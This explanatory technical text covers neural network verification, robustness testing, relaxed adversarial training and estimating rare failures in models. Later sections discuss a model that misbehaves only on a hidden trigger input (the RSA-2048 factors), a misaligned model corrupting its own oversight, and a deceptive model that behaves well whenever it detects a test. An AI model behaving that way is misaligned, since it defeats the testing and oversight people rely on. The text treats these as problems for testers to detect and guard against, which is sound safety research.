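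One competition benchmark uses a generator network that takes a distance and four numbers controlling the surroundings, and draws a vehicle at that distance from a camera. A second network estimates the distance from the image. For a given range of requested distances, the estimate must stay within a slightly wider range. The combined networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs, and α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 queries. Another benchmark joins a digit classifier to a generator that shears the image, and six tools settled all 72 of its queries.

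These proofs cover only images that the generator can produce. If it never produces images of a vehicle at night, the proofs do not cover night driving. A counterexample in the vehicle benchmark is also ambiguous, because the second network may have estimated the distance incorrectly or the generator may have drawn the vehicle in the wrong place.

### Comparing two runs or two networks

Global robustness covers every pair of nearby inputs in a region. Fukuda and colleagues define it for an output f as follows:

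for all x and x′ in the region, if every coordinate differs by at most ε, then |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ.

This is a relational property because it concerns two runs of the network. A verifier can run two copies side by side, but bounding them separately ignores how close their inputs are. In the small example, with inputs between −1 and 1, each copy's output lies between 0 and 2. Separate bounds therefore allow a difference of 2 even if ε is only 0.1.

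Bounding the differences directly works much better. If x₁ and x₂ each change by at most 0.1, then x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ each change by at most 0.2. ReLU never enlarges a difference, so this bounds the change in the output by 0.4, which is twice the true maximum of 0.2.

Requiring a classifier to give nearby inputs the same label throughout a connected region is too strict. Any classifier that uses more than one label there has a boundary between labels, and points on opposite sides can be arbitrarily close. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes the network's confidence into account. An earlier definition forbids a small change from turning a confident prediction into any other label. The paper's definition requires two nearby predictions to agree only if both are confident, which suits systems that pass uncertain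 cases to a person. A network that is never confident satisfies both definitions but isn't useful.

TwoSafe, a tool by Athavale and colleagues, tracks the two runs and the difference between them together. They report that the previous best verifier for this kind of property handled 15 ReLUs, while TwoSafe handled networks with 500 ReLUs in a layer or with six layers of 50. These networks are still far smaller than those in local robustness queries.

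Similar methods can compare two networks on the same input, such as the versions before and after a developer retrains a network or rounds its weights to save memory. The condition is then |f(x) − f′(x)| ≤ δ.

### What VNN-LIB 2.0 can express

Verifiers read properties from files in the VNN-LIB format. Each file describes a counterexample, so proving the property means showing that nothing matches the description. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that whoever writes a property has to negate it by hand. In version 1.0 of the format, a property could refer to only one network and could not mention hidden neurons.

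Benchmark designers worked around these limits by changing the networks. To compare a controller's output with a linear function of its input, one team added a connection that copied the input to the output. For relational properties, researchers merged several networks into one file. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object to merging because the verifier can no longer share bounds between identical copies of a network, and because the file it checks is not the one that people deploy.

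In version 2.0, a query can include several networks, each with any number of inputs and outputs, and can refer to hidden values. A global robustness query declares a network and a second one marked "equal-to" the first, and requires their inputs to differ by at most ε and their outputs by more than δ. The label "isomorphic-to" marks networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a model before and after retraining.

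The new format also requires authors to choose a number type. Declaring values as "real" explicitly allows the verifier to ignore rounding in the deployed network. Some properties still need workarounds because conditions can use addition, subtraction and multiplication but not functions such as sine.

All 24 main-track benchmarks in the 2026 competition had a 2.0 version. Four of the six benchmarks in the extended track existed only in the 2.0 format, including one on monotonicity and one on isomorphic networks, both based on ACAS Xu. No tool scored higher than α,β-CROWN on any of the six.

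### Counterexamples that are not faults

A valid counterexample proves that the network breaks the stated property. Whether this is a fault depends on the property.

Reluplex tested 36 ACAS Xu networks on the rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst advisory when the intruder is distant and slow, and it found counterexamples for 35. The team later judged this behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, so the rule was too strict although the counterexamples were real.

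Image robustness has a similar problem, since a small change can make an image look like another class. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) show an image of a 0 that α,β-CROWN altered until the network classified it as a 6. The altered image does resemble a 6. They call a counterexample a false positive if an expert would accept the network's new label.

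There were thousands of images, too many to inspect by hand, so other classifiers were used in place of the expert, nine for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10. A label normally counted as acceptable if about 30% of the group assigned it. By this standard, 190 of 3,320 MNIST counterexamples (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 CIFAR-10 counterexamples (3.4%) were false positives.

People then checked the counterexamples by hand for one network from each dataset. They judged most to be genuine mistakes, with false positives making up 79 of 695 (11.4%) on the MNIST network and 35 of 615 (5.7%) on the CIFAR-10 network.

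Afzal and colleagues also tried a looser property, which lets the network choose any label the group accepts for the original image. This property removed many doubtful cases, but the same MNIST network still did not look robust. The number of proofs rose only from 294 to 307, and people judged 22 of the 682 remaining counterexamples to be false positives.

A proof that a network satisfies a property can also be misleading. For example, a classifier that labels every image "dog" is perfectly robust on pictures of dogs, even though it can't tell dogs from anything else. A proof also applies only to inputs in its input set, so an ACAS Xu network could satisfy all the rules and still give bad advice in an encounter that none of them describes.

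### Writing down what an AI system should do

In 2018, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed verification as one of three ways to improve an AI system's worst-case behaviour. The other two were adversarial training, which searches for failures and trains on them, and transparency, which examines how a model works inside. Good average performance is not enough if a powerful system can do irreversible damage the first time it fails.

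The argument for verification is that a proof would rule out failures that no search had found. If finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, for example, finding the 30th takes about 34 years, but the system may still encounter it in use. Christiano was mainly concerned with malign failures, in which a model uses its abilities to do something actively harmful, so the proof would not have to show that the model does its job well.

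Christiano saw two obstacles. The first is the complexity of the model, which developers might reduce by training the model to be easy to verify. The second is the specification, which looked at first like an "unfixable deal-breaker". Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, also raised this objection in a comment. He argued that a central difficulty of AI safety is that we cannot write down a good specification of what we want, so we would have to combine verification with other methods.

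One reply is to verify only narrow conditions that any acceptable system must meet. Christiano was more hopeful about proving an "easy" property that a model satisfies with room to spare. Such a property also suits relaxations, because their bounds are loose. The ACAS Xu rules show that verifying narrow conditions can work. Reluplex used one of the rules to confirm a real fault in a network, even though they do not define good flying.

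This reply works less well when the harm is hard to describe. Engineers can express "the intruder is directly ahead" as a range of angles, but they have no comparable range for "this answer helps someone build a weapon". The rule that 35 networks broke also shows that experts can be wrong about which conditions are necessary, even in a system with five inputs. Meeting any number of necessary conditions does not prove a system is safe.

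The other reply is to learn the specification. Suppose a second model C scores how harmful an output is. The query then becomes

maximise C(x, f(x)) − t over all x in the input set,

where t is the highest acceptable score. Christiano suggested using a slow but reliable model of a human overseer as C. Developers would need it only during verification, so it could be much slower than the model they deploy. To build an overseer worth trusting, they might start with a small range of questions and use each verified model to help check the next. Another suggestion, which leads to relaxed adversarial training, does without a full specification and uses only a checker for catastrophes.

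If C gives a harmful output a low score, the verifier can correctly return yes for the query while the system remains dangerous. Afzal and colleagues used classifiers in place of an expert, and these made errors even on MNIST digits, which are much easier to recognise than harm. In the hand check, the classifiers disagreed with people on 57 of 695 counterexamples and caught only 35 of the 79 false positives.

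Shah was also concerned about the amount of computation, because a worst-case guarantee might require orders of magnitude more queries to the specification than training does, and the ratio could get worse in complex environments. Christiano replied that this need not be true if the property is easy to satisfy and the task is hard to learn.

A learned specification is also harder for the verifiers covered here to handle, because they have to relax C as well as the model. Looseness can accumulate through both networks, so a larger and more accurate C may be harder to use in a proof. The vehicle benchmark shows that a verifier can handle a generator and a learned judge together, but only five inputs varied in that benchmark.

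## Using verdicts to stress test a model

A verdict settles one query, but a tester usually wants to know how a model behaves across many inputs. Running a verifier on a whole test set bounds the model's robust accuracy, the share of images that it labels correctly and still labels correctly under every allowed change. Certified accuracy counts only the images for which a verifier has proved this.

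### Limits on robust accuracy

An image with a yes verdict is robust. An image with a no verdict is not, and neither is an image that the model mislabels without any change. An unknown image could be either, so

share of yes ≤ robust accuracy ≤ share of yes + share of unknown.

Take the wide CIFAR-10 network at ε = 2/255 from the competition report by Ladner and colleagues. It labels 85.37% of 10,000 test images correctly. α,β-CROWN certified 60.28% and timed out on 14.33%. If all the timeouts fell on correctly labelled images, the counts are:

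| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Mislabelled without any change | 1,463 |
| Counterexample found | 1,076 |
| Timed out | 1,433 |
| Proved robust | 6,028 |

Robust accuracy on this test set therefore lies between 60.28% and 74.61%. The assumption about timeouts is reasonable because an image the model mislabels is already a counterexample, so the verifier doesn't need to search for one.

There is no reason to expect the unknown images to be robust at the same rate as the rest, because the time limit leaves the hard queries unresolved. Of the 7,104 correctly labelled images with a definite verdict, 85% are robust. Assuming the same share among the unknowns would narrow the range to a robust accuracy of about 72%, but that assumption is unsupported. Dropping the unknowns from the count is no better, because it would raise the certified share to 70.4% without any new proofs.

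The lower limit also assumes that no yes verdicts are false. Ten false ones would lower it by only 0.1 percentage points, but a bug that affects many similar queries could lower it by more.

### From test images to new ones

A new photograph will almost certainly lie outside all 6,028 proved input sets, so none of the proofs applies to it. To draw conclusions about new photographs, a tester has to assume that they come from the same source as the test images and that each image is drawn independently. Dvijotham and colleagues point out that ordinary accuracy testing relies on the same assumptions.

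Under that assumption, we can calculate the sampling error with the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply to language models. Suppose that x of n images pass. For 95% confidence, the lower end of the interval is the pass rate p at which x or more passes would have a probability of only 2.5%:

Σₖ₌ₓⁿ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.025,

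where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k images from n. The upper end is the rate at which x or fewer passes would be equally unlikely.

With at least 95% confidence, the network's robust accuracy on new images from the same source lies between 59.3% and 75.5%. The lower end is based on the 6,028 proved images, and the upper end on the 7,461 images that are either proved or unknown. Sampling error adds about one point at each end, while timeouts account for more than 14 points, so settling the timeouts would narrow the range far more than testing extra images. With only 100 images, sampling error alone would be about 10 points in each direction.

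The result is the worst case within each input set, averaged across the sets. An attacker who is given a random photograph will fail at least 59% of the time, but one who can also choose the photograph needs only one vulnerable image. The interval is not valid if the deployed camera takes different kinds of pictures from those in the test set, or if the developers used the test set to choose their training settings.

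### Failures that attacks miss

Without a verifier, a tester has no lower limit on robust accuracy, and a weak attack can leave the upper limit far too high.

Gradient attacks follow the slope of the violation, and a defence can hide the slope without removing the adversarial examples. For example, if a classifier first rounds every pixel to a coarse scale, tiny changes usually don't affect the output, so the slope is zero almost everywhere. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, developed three ways around such problems and circumvented seven of the nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference.

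Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues at DeepMind described the same pattern in *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (2019). They wrote that many models looked robust against weak attacks but had essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones. Their evidence included 2018 work by Uesato, a member of the team, on the dangers of testing with weak attacks.

A stronger attack can reveal adversarial examples that a weaker one missed, but it cannot rule out others, as an exact verifier can. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) compared an exact verifier, MIPVerify, with projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated gradient steps and moves back into the input set whenever it leaves. Jia and Rinard later exploited rounding errors to make MIPVerify give wrong verdicts.

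The table shows four MNIST classifiers with the same architecture, trained with Wong and Kolter's bound. MIPVerify reached a verdict on every test image for all four, so the "true errors" are exact, apart from rounding. The last column leaves out images that the classifier mislabels even when they are unchanged.

| Largest change per pixel | Errors without changes | Errors PGD found | True errors | Vulnerable images PGD missed |
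|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

For the first classifier, Wong and Kolter could prove only that the error would not exceed 5.82%. The PGD attack's estimate was much closer to the true error than this bound was. At a perturbation limit of 0.4, however, PGD missed more than two in five of the images that had an adversarial example. Tjeng and colleagues found that it was far more likely to miss when the smallest successful change was close to the limit, which leaves few adversarial examples to find. More attempts from different starting points might have found some of them.

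Exact results were possible partly because of how these networks were trained. On a network trained with a semidefinite bound instead, PGD found errors on 11.51% of images and MIPVerify on 14.36%. But MIPVerify timed out on many images, so it could prove only that the true error rate was at most 30.81%.

### Using a verifier as an attack

A relaxation can also guide an attack towards a counterexample. In the small network from earlier, y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the property y ≤ 1.5 is false. A gradient attack that starts at (−0.5, 0) cannot move, because both neurons are off and the gradient is zero, as they are in a quarter of the input square. The triangle relaxation gives the upper bound y ≤ x₁ + 2, which is largest at x₁ = 1. Running the network on (1, 0) gives y = 2, which violates the property.

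De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, used branch and bound to search for adversarial examples when they tested their trained networks. They first ran PGD for 40 steps. During branch and bound, they checked the inputs picked out by the relaxation, as is usual, and also ran repeated gradient attacks with random settings. Each split changes the relaxation, so the relaxation can produce inputs that earlier searches never tried. They called a network empirically robust on an image only if none of these searches found an adversarial example.

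An attack can also split the problem into cases, as branch and bound does, without trying to cover them all. Finding the smallest successful change is much easier within a region where every ReLU keeps the same state. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, searched such regions directly. Their attack improved on the Carlini–Wagner attack, then considered the best, in 17 of 18 experiments, by up to 9%. The search visits only some of the regions, so failing to find a successful change doesn't prove that none exists.

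### Attack first, then verify

Kohli and colleagues describe a three-part scheme. Adversarial testing searches for the worst outcomes, robust learning trains models to meet a specification, and formal verification proves that they meet it. Kohli and colleagues call any behaviour that departs from the specification a bug, whether or not an attacker caused it.

The team's examples of adversarial testing went beyond images to agents trained by trial and error. One method searched directly for situations in which the agent earned a low reward. Another learned from experience to predict which situations would make the agent fail, then concentrated the tests on those. The team reported finding failures in minutes that random testing would have taken days to find or missed altogether. In one case, agents that navigated mazes as well as humans on average failed completely on some surprisingly simple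 mazes.

Testing tends to make a model look better than it is because it counts only the failures that someone has found. Training only on those failures has a similar weakness. Tjeng and colleagues note that adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, whereas certified training minimises an upper bound. Kohli and colleagues recommended interval bounds for training because these bounds do not depend on any particular attack.

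A tester can check a trained model in the order that α,β-CROWN uses on a single query, by attacking first and then running the verifier on the cases where the attack fails. If the verifier leaves a case undecided, the tester can find out which wrong labels it has not ruled out and start new attacks from candidate inputs from the relaxation.

If a query is still unknown, the tester can shrink the radius of the input set until the verifier returns yes. The model is then provably robust up to that radius, and the smallest successful attack gives a radius at which it is not. A large gap between the two radii could mean that the bounds are loose or that the attack is weak. More time or a tighter relaxation may show which.

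Developers also need to check each counterexample, since the mistake may be in the property rather than the network. Retraining the network changes its weights, so the old proofs no longer apply and the developers have to rerun every query, including those that returned yes the first time.

### An attacker who can change hidden values

We can think of a relaxation as giving an attacker more power than any real one has. A real attacker chooses an input, and the network computes everything else. The relaxed attacker can also choose the hidden values, as long as they satisfy the relaxation's constraints. In the Lagrangian dual of Dvijotham and colleagues, this attacker can choose each layer's values separately, but the objective penalizes every mismatch between layers.

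In the small network, the relaxed attacker can reach y = 3 by setting both hidden outputs to 1.5 instead of 1, while a real attacker can reach only y = 2. If the relaxed attacker cannot break a property, no real input can break it.

Relaxed adversarial training, an idea from AI alignment, gives an attacker similar freedom for a different reason. Ordinary adversarial training needs an actual input that makes the model behave badly, but some inputs are too hard to produce in advance. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, a post based on work at OpenAI with guidance from Paul Christiano, gives the example of a model that misbehaves only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a large number that nobody has factored. No attacker can produce that input today, but someone may publish the factors after the model is in use.

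The proposal lets the attacker describe a situation instead of producing it. For example, the attacker could submit the description "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048", which the post calls a pseudo-input. An overseer then estimates how likely the situation is to arise and how likely the model is to behave unacceptably in it. Training penalises the model when the two estimates together indicate a high risk.

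Christiano set two conditions for this to work. The model must be able to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and the attacker must be able to easily find a pseudo-input on which the model behaves unacceptably, if one exists. The first condition resembles the need for a tight relaxation in verification, because an attacker with too much freedom in choosing pseudo-inputs can make a model fail even if it is safe on every real input. The second resembles soundness, which follows from weak duality.

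Relaxed adversarial training has no such proof. The attacker might overlook a bad situation, or the overseer might misjudge one. The post suggests building the overseer from a strengthened version of the model, which would require preventing a misaligned model from corrupting its own oversight.

Suppose that in the RSA-2048 example, one neuron turns on only when the input contains the correct factors, and this neuron triggers the bad behaviour. If the relaxation is loose enough, the verifier's attacker can turn the neuron on without factoring anything, so the verifier would not certify the model. But with the same relaxation, the verifier would also fail to certify a model whose trigger was impossible, such as an input containing nontrivial factors of a prime number.

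*Latent adversarial training* is between the two. It searches for small changes to a model's hidden activations that cause bad behaviour, and trains the model to withstand them. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, note that it can work even when searching over inputs is hard. However, a failed search over activations proves no more than a failed search over inputs.

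### Estimating how often a model fails

A verdict of no does not show whether failures are rare or common. If the small network's inputs are spread evenly over the square, y exceeds 1.5 for about 14% of them and 1.99 for about 0.25%, but a verifier would correctly return no for both limits. A tester who expects some failures may care more about how often they occur than about the verdict.

Random testing can measure common failures but gives weak evidence about rare ones. The post on relaxed adversarial training uses a simple model to show this. Suppose a model behaves acceptably in all m independent tests, and that before testing we considered every failure rate equally likely. The probability of at least one failure in n later uses is then

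n/(m + n + 1).

After a million tests without a failure, the estimated chance of at least one failure is about 0.1% over the next thousand uses but about 50% over the next million. Many AI systems run far more often in use than in testing, and their inputs also change.

Wu and Hilton looked for better ways to estimate the probability of rare failures. They used small transformers with one, two or four layers and defined eight kinds of random input, such as strings of hexadecimal characters. They counted an output as a "failure" if the model's most likely next token was a particular target. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs, then chose targets with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

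Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times. For a failure with a probability of one in a million, a random sample of that size would contain no examples about 94% of the time. Wu and Hilton tried two alternatives:

- **Importance sampling** searches for inputs that make the target more likely and corrects for the search. If it makes an input 10,000 times as likely as before, a failure on that input counts as only 1/10,000 of a failure.
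- **Activation extrapolation** estimates the probability from hidden values or output scores. The better version splits the model's final hidden vector into two parts, treats them as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

Both versions of importance sampling were more accurate than either version of activation extrapolation. All four methods did better than random sampling, though the simplest was only barely better. Importance sampling has to find real failures, and if its search finds none, its estimate is zero, even though the estimate is correct on average over repeated runs. Activation extrapolation can estimate a probability even when no failure has been found, but the estimate may be wrong if the two parts are not independent.

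Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic scrambling function. Finding an input that produces a particular output would be infeasible, but estimating that output's probability is easy if the outputs behave like random values. They also suggest training a model to lower its estimated failure probability. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, but if it comes from activation extrapolation, the training could reduce failures that no search has found.

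Their experiments covered only single tokens and inputs with independent tokens, not the long answers and actions that matter most in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) keeps the task and presents a new estimator that uses the model's final-layer activations.

### Proven lower bounds for language models

Nazeri and colleagues study a different source of chance, the model's random choice of tokens. They fix one prompt and ask how likely the model is to give a harmful answer. A separate program decides whether an answer is harmful. The method assumes that once the beginning of an answer is harmful, nothing added later can make it harmless.

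All possible answers form a tree, with one branch for each possible next token. The probability of reaching any point in the tree is the product of the token probabilities leading to it. If three tokens with probabilities 0.1, 0.2 and 0.05 lead to a harmful answer, that branch contributes 0.001. Adding up the harmful branches found so far gives a lower bound on the total probability of a harmful answer, because the unexplored branches can only add to it. The search is guided by a direction in the model's hidden values that separates harmful from harmless answers, and if it separates them poorly, the bound is weaker but still valid.

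One experiment tested Llama 3.2 3B Instruct on a request for dangerous information and counted an answer as harmful if it contained any word on a short list. Random sampling and a tree search could each generate 1,000 tokens. Random sampling found no harmful answers, which put the probability of one between zero and 5.2% at 95% confidence. At a temperature of 1, the tree search proved that the probability was at least 4.3 × 10⁻⁷. At a temperature of 0.2, which makes the model favour its most likely tokens more strongly, the proven lower bound fell to 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁹.

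This lower bound can prove that a model sometimes gives answers the checker counts as harmful, but not that the model is safe. The upper bound still comes from sampling, so it holds only at a chosen confidence level. Lowering it to one in a million at 95% confidence would take about 3.7 million sampled answers, none of them harmful. The result also covers only one prompt and one set of sampling settings, and any mistakes in the word list carry over to it.

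### Choosing between a proof and an estimate

| Method | What it can establish | What the result depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Sound verifier | No violation anywhere in an input set | The property, the input set and correct arithmetic |
| Random sampling | A range for the failure rate, at a chosen confidence | Independent samples that resemble later use |
| Importance sampling | An estimate of a rare failure rate | The input distribution and a search that finds failures |
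| Activation extrapolation | An estimate without any observed failure | The input distribution and a model of the hidden values |
| Tree search | A proven lower bound on harm for one prompt | The harm checker and the sampling settings |

A proof is most useful when an attacker can choose the input, because a failure that is rare under random inputs may still be easy to provoke. It also suits systems in which a single failure would be unacceptable, as long as the property is precise and the network is small enough to verify. An estimate is more useful when failures are unavoidable and developers need to know whether a change has made them rarer. It can also be the only practical choice for a model that verifiers cannot handle, which is why NNV, one of the competition's verifiers, includes a statistical method. According to Ladner and colleagues, this method scales better to large networks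 and input sets but provides only probabilistic guarantees.

Wu and Hilton suggest that estimates might be useful even when a model may be trying to hide its behaviour. A deceptive model might behave well whenever it detects a test. Testers could define a distribution broad enough to give every possible real input at least a tiny probability, then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic. They would need an extremely strict definition of catastrophe, because the model might otherwise meet it by accident on random inputs, and an estimator that works at probabilities far too small to check by sampling.
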